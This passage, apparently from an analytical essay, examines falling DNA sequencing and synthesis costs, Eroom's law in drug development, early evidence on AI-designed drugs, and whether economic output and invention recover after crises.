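NHGRI's series stops in 2022, so later figures come mostly from companies that sell sequencing machines. Illumina's list price for a genome on its NovaSeq X is $200, according to *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*. In 2022, Ultima Genomics, a Californian start-up that replaced the flow cell with a cheaper silicon wafer, promised a $100 genome. In February 2025, Ultima Genomics (2025) lowered the figure to $80. A year later, Element Biosciences (2026) announced VITARI, a benchtop machine that it said would sequence a genome for $100 and start shipping in the second half of 2026. The lowest claim so far is the $60 genome that Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised in October 2026.

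These prices essentially cover the supplies used up in a sequencing run. Ultima's $80 price covers about 333 million reads at $0.24 per million. Element charges $1 per billion bases, according to *Element Previews High-Throughput VITARI* (2026), so a genome at 30-fold coverage, which takes 90 billion bases, costs $90.

The machine costs extra. VITARI sells for $689,000 and can read about 33 genomes in a 36-hour run. Over three years of continuous use, the purchase price would add about $28 to each genome. With one run a week, it would add about $130, more than the cost of supplies. Ultima's larger current model costs $1.25 million and can sequence over 60,000 genomes a year, according to Ultima Genomics. At full capacity, that adds only $7 per genome over three years, but few laboratories have 60,000 genomes a year to sequence. At 5,000 a year, the machine adds $83, bringing the cost of the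 $60 genome to $143, excluding labor for sample preparation.

Part of the apparent fall from $1,000 to $60 per genome comes from counting fewer costs. Illumina's *The 1000 Dollar Genome* stated in a footnote that the company's $1,000 figure included sample preparation, instrument depreciation and labour.

Customers pay considerably more than the vendors' headline figures. According to CGSI's *Bio-Tech update*, a University of Wisconsin facility that uses a NovaSeq X charges $2,050 for enough reads to cover about four genomes, or roughly $500 each, including consulting and support. Human Longevity (2026), a health company, began selling a genome with automated interpretation to the public for $599 in August 2026. Interpretation by people costs even more, and cheaper sequencing does not reduce that cost. The Genetic Literacy Project put clinical interpretation and counselling at several thousand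 dollars in 2023.

There is also some dispute about whether the cheapest genomes are as good as more expensive ones. Illumina (2025) reported that Ultima's accuracy figures leave out 4.2 percent of the genome, and that Ultima's machine makes six times as many single-letter errors as Illumina's on the full benchmark. Illumina has an interest in this result, so it needs independent confirmation. But the excluded regions suggest that two products called "a genome" may not contain the same data.

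Even at the vendors' quoted prices, the cost of sequencing has fallen far less than a thousandfold per decade. The drop from NHGRI's $1,245 in October 2015 to Ultima's $60 in October 2026 is 21-fold over 11 years, or about 16-fold per decade. This comparison overstates the fall, because NHGRI's figure includes instruments and labour. Using Illumina's $200 instead of Ultima's $60 gives a fall of about 5-fold per decade.

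### Competition

Robert Carlson, whose early data made DNA costs a basis for forecasting, attributed the plateau in prices mainly to a lack of real competition. In *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* (2014), he argued that Illumina was improving its machines but had no reason to pass the gains on to customers. He expected no substantial fall in prices until a serious rival threatened Illumina's market share.

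This is plausible because NHGRI's "costs" include what its centres paid for machines and chemicals, and therefore Illumina's profit margin. A flat curve could mean that the technology had stopped improving, or that Illumina was keeping the savings instead of lowering its prices.

The timing of later price cuts partly supports Carlson. Costs fell more than threefold in 2015, when Illumina had hardly any competition, which counts against him. They then fell slowly until 2022, when Ultima and Element announced competing machines and the Chinese manufacturer MGI began selling in the United States after a long patent dispute ended. Sequencing a genome then cost about $600, and within months Illumina announced the NovaSeq X, which would do it for $200. Illumina must have been developing that machine for years, so the new competitors can't have caused its invention, but they may well have influenced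 what Illumina charged for using it.

Companies were also competing during the steep fall in sequencing costs after 2007. IEEE Spectrum's *Genome as Commodity* lists three companies' offers from the early years of the new machines: $68,500 from Knome, $48,000 from Illumina, and $5,000 from Complete Genomics for orders of a thousand or more. The effects of competition and new technology are hard to separate in this period because the technology allowed new companies to enter the market.

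The Swiss drug and diagnostics company Roche launched its own sequencer, AXELIOS 1, in June 2026 (Roche, 2026). Barchart's *Why Illumina (ILMN) Stock Is Down Today* gives its price as $750,000, against $985,000 to $1.25 million for Illumina's NovaSeq X machines, and puts Illumina's market share at an estimated 70 percent. An analyst quoted by MedTech Dive called Roche's sequencer the "greatest credible competitive threat in years". If Carlson is right, the prices laboratories actually pay should fall noticeably over the next few years.

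In his latest update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Carlson takes his newest sequencing data from Ultima's UG 100. He reports that the machine can sequence more than 30,000 genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start a run. He also finds that sequencing productivity, measured in bases per person per day, has recently grown much faster than Moore's law. Prices can still fall slowly while productivity grows this fast, because saving labour does little to lower the price of a genome if most of the money goes on chemicals and machines.

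### Writing DNA

Chemists make DNA by adding one base at a time to a growing strand. Additions occasionally fail, so longer strands are less likely to come out complete. If 99.5 percent of additions succeed, about 37 percent of strands 200 bases long come out complete, but fewer than 1 percent of strands 1,000 bases long do. Manufacturers therefore make short strands, called oligonucleotides or oligos, and join them into genes. Many genes are over a thousand bases long, so the price of a gene depends on the price of the oligos and the cost of joining and checking them.

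Carlson collected prices for both products.

| Year | Short oligos, per base | Genes, per base |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $0.15 | $4.00 |
| 2006 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 2009 | $0.08 | $0.39 |
| 2014 | $0.06 | $0.15 |
| 2016 | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| 2017 | $0.05 | $0.02 |

Genes cost $25 per base in 1999, and their price fell 1,250-fold over the next 18 years. That is about 50-fold per decade, nearly the same as the recent rate for AI chips. The price of the oligos in the table, which manufacturers make in columns that each produce a large amount of one sequence, fell only threefold between 2003 and 2017.

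By 2016 a finished gene cost less per base than these oligos, because manufacturers had begun making oligos on arrays, surfaces that hold tiny amounts of many different sequences. As in sequencing, one round of chemistry now acts on many strands at once. The price of genes fell fivefold between 2014 and 2016, after falling less than sevenfold in the previous eight years.

Since then there has been no clear progress on price. Elegen, which makes long pieces of DNA to order, charged $0.07 per base pair in January 2026, more than three times Carlson's figure for 2017. The two prices probably aren't for the same product, because suppliers differ in the length and accuracy of the DNA they deliver, so they don't show that synthesis has become more expensive. But they also don't suggest that it has kept getting cheaper at the old rate. At $0.07 each, as many base pairs as there are in a human genome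 would cost $210 million, not including the enormous job of joining them together, while reading a genome costs a few hundred dollars.

Carlson can no longer extend his productivity series for synthesis. He writes in the 2025 update that no new synthesis instruments or relevant performance figures have appeared since 2008, although private machines must have improved a good deal.

In *On DNA and Transistors*, Carlson argues that the business of writing DNA develops differently from the business of making chips. A better computer needs more transistors, so demand for transistors keeps rising. A company that designs a microbe to produce a chemical needs synthetic DNA only while it is experimenting, because once the design works, the microbe copies the DNA for free. Demand for synthetic DNA therefore grew only about as fast as its price fell, so the industry's total revenue hardly increased,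 and many suppliers sold below cost and went bankrupt. Investors' losses, rather than better technology, may explain some of the price fall in his table. Carlson writes that "there is no technological determinism here" and expects prices to rise occasionally.

Future savings may have to come from assembly, the joining of short DNA strands (oligos) into genes. Carlson reports that suppliers claim prices between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base for oligos made on arrays. Even the top of that range is a twentieth of the per-base price of a gene in 2017, so most of a gene's price must come from joining, checking and selling. The usual assembly methods join pieces whose ends match, and they make mistakes when a sequence contains many similar stretches. Sidewinder, a method developed at Caltech, gives each piece a temporary tag that determines which piece it joins, like a page number, and removes the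 tags after joining. This could make long and repetitive sequences much easier to build, but the method is too new to have had a visible effect on prices.

### Exponential or stepwise?

Sequencing costs fell at a steady exponential rate between 2001 and 2007, halving about every 20 months with few interruptions while the centres refined one method. But a steady rate fits the whole period to 2022 poorly. A constant rate connecting the 2001 and 2022 costs would be about 350-fold per decade, which would put the cost in October 2011 at about $260,000 instead of the actual $7,743.

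Forecasts based on the latest trend would have done badly too. Extending the trend of 2001 to 2007 would have given a cost of about $1.3 million for sequencing a genome in October 2011, 170 times too high. Extending the trend of the four years before October 2011 would have given a cost of $8 in October 2015, 150 times too low.

A few jumps separated by slow improvement fit these data better. The largest jump came from a new sequencing method. A smaller one in 2015 came from running the same chemistry at a larger scale, and another in 2022 and 2023 came from new machines and probably competition. Gene synthesis has also had at least one jump, with the move to arrays. Its price decline looks smoother overall, but it is hard to be sure with so few data points.

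Defenders of the exponential view can reply that Kurzweil's trend in computing also depended on changes of technology. But sequencing has made only one change on the scale he had in mind, which isn't enough to establish how often they come. Another could arrive soon and produce a second thousandfold fall in cost, but the cost curve doesn't show when. At the rate since 2011, which is between 5-fold and 16-fold per decade for most of the comparisons above, a fall that large would take between 25 and 43 years.

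## From cheaper biological tools to new medicines

DNA sequencing is one of several laboratory tools that have improved by large factors. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) gives other examples. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year. Working out a protein's shape with X-rays takes at least a thousand times less labour than it did 50 years earlier, and testing a collection of compounds against a protein has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. According to an essay by Markov Bio, the number of cells profiled per study in the Human Cell Atlas, a catalogue of human cell types, has grown more than 2,000-fold per decade, with each tenfold increase taking slightly under three years.

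For 60 years, new drugs became more expensive to develop. They should have become cheaper or quicker to develop if faster tools produced faster change in medicine, which is premise four.

### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), the industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the drug industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development (R&D). This ratio halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a fall of about 2.2-fold per decade and roughly 100-fold in total. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

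The number of approvals did not fall. It stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending grew enormously.

Counting approvals is a crude way to measure medical progress, because a drug that cures a common disease counts the same as one that barely helps. An approval today also requires different evidence from an approval in the 1960s. But financial measures, which reflect how much buyers value each drug, have declined too, though later. According to Scannell's later essay *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the industry's profits were about twice its R&D spending in the early 1960s but are now lower than its R&D spending. Investors didn't see the decline until about 2000 because profits were growing.

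Scannell and his co-authors proposed four main causes in 2012.

- **The "better than the Beatles" problem.** A new drug has to improve on every good old one. Old drugs become very cheap when their patents expire and work as well as ever, as if pop musicians had to compete with free Beatles records that nobody tired of.
- **The cautious regulator.** Each safety scandal leads regulators to demand more evidence, and they rarely relax the rules afterwards.
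- **The tendency to throw money at it.** Research paid well for decades, so companies added staff and projects without much regard to what each one contributed.
- **The bias towards basic research and brute force.** Companies came to rely on molecular biology and mass screening, and overestimated how well these methods pick out drugs that work in people.

The first cause has probably become stronger. Scannell reports that generic drugs rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 percent today, often at about a tenth of the original price. These cheap generics steer companies away from diseases that medicine already treats well and towards those, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, on which the companies' methods have worked badly. This shift could explain a long decline without any shortage of ideas. Scannell thinks there is no shortage, because chemists could make a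 practically infinite number of compounds and many possible drug targets remain unexplored.

A popular alternative explanation is that companies have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". Scannell and Bosley object that this is often circular, because people judge how hard the remaining fruit is to reach by how expensive research has become. They wanted to identify the fruit, and they found their answer in the fourth cause.

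### Approvals since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010, as Ringel, Scannell and colleagues described in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall. The FDA now approves roughly twice as many new drugs a year as it did before 2010. If spending had stayed flat, this doubling would have reversed one of the more than six halvings in new drugs per dollar of research spending.

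The yearly number of new drug approvals has shown no clear upward trend for nearly a decade. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives 46 approvals for 2017, 59 for 2018, 37 for 2022 and 46 for 2025, with a ten-year average of about 47. But the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 drugs by 9 October, a pace of about 60 for the whole year, which would roughly equal 2018.

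Part of the increase comes from drugs that few people need. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, defined in the US as those with fewer than 200,000 patients. Scannell notes that the average number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen as approvals have risen. Approval totals also count every drug equally. The 2026 list includes two drugs for an extremely rare disease in which muscle and other soft tissue turns to bone, three substances that only make scans clearer, a pill for obesity, and a drug for metastatic pancreatic cancer.

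Recent estimates of spending per drug differ about threefold. The review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites an older figure of $2.6 billion per approved drug and a newer one of $879 million, based on data from 2000 to 2018. These correspond to about 0.4 and 1.1 drugs per billion dollars. The gap mostly reflects different samples and methods rather than a fall in costs. With estimates this uncertain, nobody can measure a modest recovery in drugs per dollar very precisely, but a threefold error could not produce a hundredfold decline.

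### Why better models matter more than more compounds

Before testing a drug in people, companies test it in a model that stands in for a patient, such as a protein in a dish, a culture of tumour cells or a mouse. Scannell and Bosley use the term "predictive validity" for how well a model ranks drugs. They measure it as the correlation between drugs' scores in the model and their effects in people, where 1 means the model gives the same ranking as testing every drug in patients would, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

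Their model gives every drug candidate two scores, one from the laboratory and one for its true merit in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve, and predictive validity is the correlation between them. A company keeps only candidates whose laboratory score passes a threshold. If it screens more candidates, it can set a stricter threshold and still keep enough of them.

Suppose one candidate in 100 would really work. The table uses their formula to show what share of the chosen compounds would work if a company kept either the top thousandth or the top ten-thousandth of those it screened.

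| Predictive validity (correlation) | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

At a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many compounds raises the success rate from 14 to 21 percent. Increasing the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 23 percent. At a correlation of 0.2, screening ten times as many compounds has almost no effect on the success rate. Scannell and Bosley find that, over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in the correlation affects the success rate more than a tenfold increase in screening. They suspect that most researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as too small to notice.

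In one of their examples, one candidate in ten would work, and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 yields one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Two tests in a row with correlations of 0.7 yield one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 yield one for every 70. The candidates that pass the single test also include a higher share of good drugs, so the extra testing doesn't make up for the weaker models.

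These calculations show that a small loss of validity could have cancelled large gains in speed, but not that validity actually fell, and companies rarely know the correlation for the models they use. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that validity did fall, and they propose a plausible mechanism. Companies use good models to find good drugs, and once those drugs are cheap, there is little money in looking for more, so companies stop using the models. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure worked well enough for this to happen. Models of Alzheimer's disease and advanced cancers have worked badly, and researchers still use them because patients still need drugs for those diseases.

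The hypothesis also fits the recovery after 2010. Many rare diseases come from a fault in one gene, and cheap sequencing helps researchers find the fault, choose patients who have it and build a disease model with the same fault. Sequencing has helped much less with common diseases in which single genes have little effect.

Companies have a weak incentive to build better models. A company can patent a new molecule, but once a trial proves that a new way of attacking a disease works, competitors can copy the approach without paying for the model that led to it. According to Scannell, around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials as of 2018, and companies had chosen them using models that almost everyone involved considered inadequate.

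### How much time faster discovery can save

Even excellent laboratory tools speed up only part of drug development. Suppose a drug takes 12 years from the first idea to approval, and discovery takes four of those years. If discovery became instant, the other eight years would remain, and the whole process would be 12 / 8 = 1.5 times as fast.

The general formula is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a stage takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

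overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

In the example, *f* is one third and *s* is infinite, so the overall speedup is 1 / (2/3) = 1.5. The part that stays slow limits the overall speedup, however large *s* becomes.

*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* reports that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for clinical development, which is testing in people. If every other step became instant, a 10-year process would run 10 / 8.3 = 1.2 times as fast, and a 15-year process 15 / 8.3 = 1.8 times as fast. For cancer drugs, the trials alone average 10.8 years, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

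With a 12-year total, halving the time in trials would give a speed-up of about 1.5, slightly more than eliminating all the work before and after them. Faster paperwork would help less. The FDA has started a pilot programme meant to cut its review of some applications from 10–12 months to one or two, which would make a 12-year process about 7 percent faster. (Its first decision under the programme helped to relaunch an old antibiotic.)

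The formula applies to the time it takes to develop one drug and doesn't limit how many drugs reach the market each year. That number could rise if companies ran many more projects in parallel or if a larger share of projects succeeded. The success rate has a lot of room to improve, since only about 7.9 percent of the drugs that enter trials are approved. Developers therefore pay to test about 13 drugs in people for each one that reaches the market.

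### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known success of AI in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. In 2020, its median score was about 92 out of 100 at CASP14, a blind test in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have solved but not published. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for over 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as experiments had determined.

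Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its value for medicine is less clear, because knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it but doesn't tell them whether blocking that protein will help a patient. The labour needed to determine a protein structure had already fallen a thousandfold during the decades of Eroom's law, yet the cost per drug kept rising. Scannell sees AI's progress on protein folding as part of a long partnership between biology and computing that overlapped with this decline in the productivity of drug research.

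### AI-designed drugs in trials

Clinical trials have three main phases. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe, using a small group of people. Phase II is the first real test of whether it works in patients, and Phase III checks the result in a much larger group.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) tracked drugs from over 100 companies founded around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports their counts for 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. The table gives standard 95 percent intervals for samples of this size.

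| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | about 40% |

The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the usual interpretation, which is that AI produces molecules that dissolve, reach the right tissue and aren't toxic, so they pass Phase I. Success in Phase II depends on whether the biological idea behind the drug was right, and AI has brought no visible improvement in Phase II.

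The first half of this reading may be too generous. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues argue that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The sample also includes vaccines and old drugs that AI matched to new diseases. The second half rests on ten compounds, which are too few to rule out a true Phase II rate well above the historical one or much worse than it.

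If the Phase I figure is right and success rates in the later phases stay the same, the share of drugs that win approval would rise from 7.9 percent to between 11 and 17 percent. Developers would need six to nine candidates per approval instead of 13. That would be a real gain, but costs would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of candidates, because Phase I failures are the cheapest. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group, whose analysis produced the success rates, also judged the net effect positive but modest.

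Two drugs have gone furthest. The first is rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal within a few years. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to refining the molecule, compared with a typical four to five years. Cutting three years from a 12-year process would make it 1.3 times as fast.

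*Redefining drug discovery* reports that 71 patients took part in the Phase IIa trial at 21 sites in China. Xu and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity, measured as the volume of air a patient can force out, rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. This is encouraging because lung capacity normally only declines in patients with this disease. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, the groups were small, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two averages overlap.

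Rentosertib entered Phase I in 2021. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, reports in *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) that the drug had reached Phase III by October 2026. Discovery took a year and a half, and the drug has already spent about five years in trials.

The second drug, zasocitinib, has much stronger evidence. It is a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that the Japanese company Takeda bought for $4 billion. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports two Phase III trials in which psoriasis improved by at least 90 percent after 16 weeks in 61 and 52 percent of patients on zasocitinib, compared with 5 and 4 percent on placebo and 17 and 16 percent on apremilast, an existing pill. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports a later trial against Sotyktu, a Bristol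 Myers Squibb drug with the same target. Zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of over 35 percent of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug depends partly on the definition. BioSpace calls it AI-designed, but its original developer, Nimbus Therapeutics, relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules. Computers helped chemists find a better molecule for a protein that companies already knew was worth targeting, which fits the view that these methods are good at chemistry. Rentosertib is a better test of whether they can find new biology, because AI also chose its target, but the evidence for it is far more limited.

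Some AI drug programmes have also failed. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, lists a Recursion Pharmaceuticals drug with limited efficacy and an Exscientia programme that the company stopped after a competitor's data looked poor. BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug failed. Most drugs fail, so a handful of cases is weak evidence about AI in particular. But IntuitionLabs finds that, as of October 2026, the FDA has not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, and neither rentosertib nor zasocitinib is on the agency's list of approvals for the year.

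### A gene-editing treatment for one infant

A striking recent case of speed in medicine involved a single patient, a boy known as KJ, who was born in Philadelphia in 2024 with CPS1 deficiency. In this rare genetic disease, the liver can't dispose of the ammonia the body makes when it breaks down protein. Ammonia damages the brain, and about half of babies with the severe form die early.

Musunuru, Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues described his treatment in *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (2025). They designed a base editor, a molecule that changes one chosen letter of DNA, to correct one of his mutations. They tested it in cells and animals, had it manufactured, and got the FDA's permission, all within about six months. The instructions for making the editor traveled to his liver in tiny fat particles. He received his first infusion when he was about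 seven months old and a second, larger one about a month later.

In the seven weeks after the first infusion, KJ could eat more protein, and his doctors halved the dose of a drug that removes nitrogen from the body. He had no serious side effects. The team did not take a liver sample, which would have been risky in so small a child, so they don't know how many cells the editor corrected. With one patient and no comparison group, they can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the treatment.

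Six months is far shorter than 10 to 15 years, and regulators have noticed. In November 2025 two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, proposed a way to approve treatments of this kind when a conventional trial is impossible. Approval would rely on a plausible biological mechanism and results in a few consecutive patients.

But the case was unusually favourable. The doctors knew which letter of DNA was wrong, and the liver is the easiest organ to reach with fat particles. The child might well have died without treatment, which justified a risk that would be unacceptable in a healthy person. In Scannell's terms, the team had a model with very high predictive validity. Most cases of Alzheimer's disease and heart failure don't come from a single wrong letter, so the same method can't treat them, however fast it becomes. It could help greatly with the thousands of diseases that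 come from one faulty gene, if developers can reuse most of the treatment and replace only the part that finds the mutation.

### Could AI compress a century of biology into a decade?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of rapid progress in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to compress the progress that human biologists would make in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He defines powerful AI as systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running in millions of copies.

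He bases this on AI doing everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, telling people or robots how to run them, and inventing new methods, rather than on faster data analysis. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of broad advances such as CRISPR gene editing and cheap sequencing. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that a shortage of talent limits how often they happen. If so, a vast supply of talent could produce such advances perhaps ten times as often.

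Even if discoveries come faster, the resulting drugs must still be tested in people. Clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years, so a typical drug could win approval within a ten-year window only if it entered trials in the first 1.7 years. It could not finish within a five-year window. A tenfold increase in discoveries could therefore be under way in laboratories for most of a decade before many patients noticed.

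Amodei accepts that cells, animals and people respond at their own pace, which is why he forecasts a tenfold acceleration and not a hundredfold one. But he thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs have small effects, which take many patients to distinguish from chance. The COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, moved through trials much faster. The statistics partly support him, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large.

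Zasocitinib shows how far this helps. With success rates of 61 percent on the drug and 5 percent on placebo, about 20 patients in each group would almost always have been enough to show that it works. Takeda's application covers nearly 3,000 patients, some of whom it followed for a year, and numbers that large are useful for finding side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. Some harms also take years to appear. Regulators may accept less certainty for a fatal disease, as they did for KJ, but they probably shouldn't for a pill that millions of people with a skin disease might take for decades.

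Amodei also suggests that AI could speed up trials by predicting better which drugs will work, so that fewer trials fail. This is close to Scannell's diagnosis, since it amounts to raising predictive validity, but they disagree about how soon AI can do it. Scannell expects a modest effect in the near term because AI has to learn from data, and for the diseases that most need new drugs, the data come largely from the same poor disease models whose results have misled researchers for decades. Producing better data takes money and laboratory time. However, his essay discusses the AI of the early 2020s, while Amodei is writing about systems that could plan and run the missing experiments themselves.

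Markov Bio takes a position in between. It agrees that medicine has not advanced as fast as its research tools, and blames the habit of looking for mechanisms that humans can understand. It would instead train AI to predict directly how living systems respond to treatment. It expects the main limit over the next few decades to be laboratory capacity to run experiments on good biological stand-ins for patients. Even in this optimistic view, extra computing power would ease that limit only indirectly.

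Phase II success rates should eventually settle much of this question, because they depend directly on whether researchers chose the right biology. About 50 completed programmes would usually be enough to distinguish a true success rate of 60 percent from the historical rate of 40 percent. Jayatunga and colleagues had ten completed programmes, but 67 of their 75 compounds were still in trials in 2023.

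## Financial crashes, investment booms and shortages

Premise three is that crashes only change when the curves reach a given point. Kurzweil made a stronger claim about recessions. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he modelled them, including the Great Depression, as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth, and wrote that after each one the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without the recession. This claim is about output, the total amount an economy produces. Technology needs a separate test, because a country could permanently lose a tenth of its output while its computer chips kept improving at the old rate.

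Under Kurzweil's equations, knowledge would not return to its old path after a shock. In his basic model, knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge that already exists. If a shock destroyed a tenth of it, the rest would keep growing at the same percentage rate, and the total would stay a tenth below the old path permanently.

But recessions destroy very little knowledge. Designs and skills mostly survive even when factories stand idle and people lose their jobs. So output could return to its old path once demand recovers, provided research continued in the meantime.

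The blogger orthonormal (2011), in the LessWrong post *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, was struck that US output since the Civil War had stayed close to steady growth of 3.5 percent a year. The Depression had pushed output below that trend, and the Second World War and the postwar recovery had brought it back. One commenter noted that if growth depended only on the current size of the economy, shocks should accumulate instead of cancelling out. Another pointed out that the trend implied a surge after the 2008 crisis as large as the slump.

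### Output after recessions

Economists traditionally treated recessions as temporary dips below a trend. *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (Nelson and Plosser, 1982) argued that American output behaves more like a random walk, in which every shock affects output in all later years.

The answer for the United States depends heavily on the Great Depression. In *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP*, Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers used revised estimates of output per person over a century and found that it returned to a steady trend. Shocks before the Second World War had no lasting effect, but those after it seemed to. De Long and Summers suggested that government policy had by then smoothed out most of the temporary ups and downs, leaving mainly lasting changes in the data.

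Murray and Nelson (2002), in *The Great Depression and Output Persistence*, reached the opposite conclusion with data for 1870 to 1994. Their model lets the economy switch between calm and turbulent periods, so the large swings of the 1930s have less influence on the estimate for normal times. In this model, shocks to output seemed to persist indefinitely.

The Depression is thus the best case for Kurzweil's claim, but "snaps back" overstates how fast output recovered. The recovery from 1934 to 1939 was much weaker than standard theory predicts, and output took more than a decade to return to its earlier growth path, which it did only with the war.

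*Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) compared output before and after financial and political crises in 190 countries and found no significant rebound after financial crises. Their later summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), put the lasting loss at 5 percent of output for a balance-of-payments crisis, 10 percent for a banking crisis, and 15 percent for both together. Growth usually returned to its old rate, without the period of faster growth needed to recover the lost output.

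Their statistical method could have exaggerated how long losses last, since small errors in such a model can distort its long-run results. *Is economic recovery a myth?*, a study from the Dutch research institute CPB, therefore estimated the loss at each later date directly. It found that an average banking crisis reduced output by up to 9 percent, with no recovery within seven years. Later signs of recovery were too weak to distinguish from chance.

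The expected surge in output after the 2008 crisis did not happen. Fatás and Summers reported in *Hysteresis and fiscal policy during the Global Crisis* (2016) that output was still far from its earlier trend in every advanced economy, and that no forecast at the time showed the gap closing. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena report in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* that output in advanced economies stayed far below those trends for over a decade.

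Cerra and Saxena argue that countries do not typically have growth booms before crises. They are answering the objection that if a credit bubble had inflated output before 2008, some of the apparent loss was only the bubble disappearing. They also warn that economists often estimate an economy's potential output by smoothing its actual output, so several bad years lower the estimate. In the United States, the gap between actual and potential output closed largely because economists lowered their estimates of the potential.

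Banking crises have ended in all three ways. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 had level shifts, returning to their old growth rates but never making up the initial loss. Japan and Thailand had rate shifts, growing more slowly than before and falling further behind their old trends. Turkey eventually returned to trend after its crisis of 2000, and Mexico outgrew its old trend after 1994. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, studied 122 recessions in 23 countries over 50 years and found that a high proportion were followed by lower output or even lower growth.

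Kurzweil's claim is therefore wrong as a general rule for output, though the weaker premise often holds. In an economy growing 3.5 percent a year, a permanent 10 percent loss sets output back about three years, and a 15 percent loss sets it back nearly five. Drops in the growth rate, such as Japan's, are a much bigger problem.

### Invention during the Great Depression

The economic historian Alexander Field made the strongest case that technology kept advancing through the worst slump of the twentieth century. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), he measured total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when people find better ways to use their existing workers and machines. Field compared 1929 with 1941 because productivity looks poor in the middle of a slump, when companies keep machines and staff they aren't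 fully using.

| Period | Productivity growth per year, US private economy outside farming |
|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 2.02% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.31% |
| 1948–1973 | 1.90% |

Between 1929 and 1941, the output from the same labour and capital rose by about 32 percent. Field credited industrial research and new roads, among other things. Research staff in American manufacturing grew from about 11,000 in 1933 to almost 28,000 in 1940.

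*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) rejects the claim that the 1930s had the century's fastest productivity growth. It covers more industries and measures workers' skills better, which lowers estimated productivity growth. There is also some doubt about using 1941 as the end point, because the United States was already producing for the war by then. Neither objection implies that technical progress stopped. It may have been good but not record-breaking, which would still be remarkable given how weak output was.

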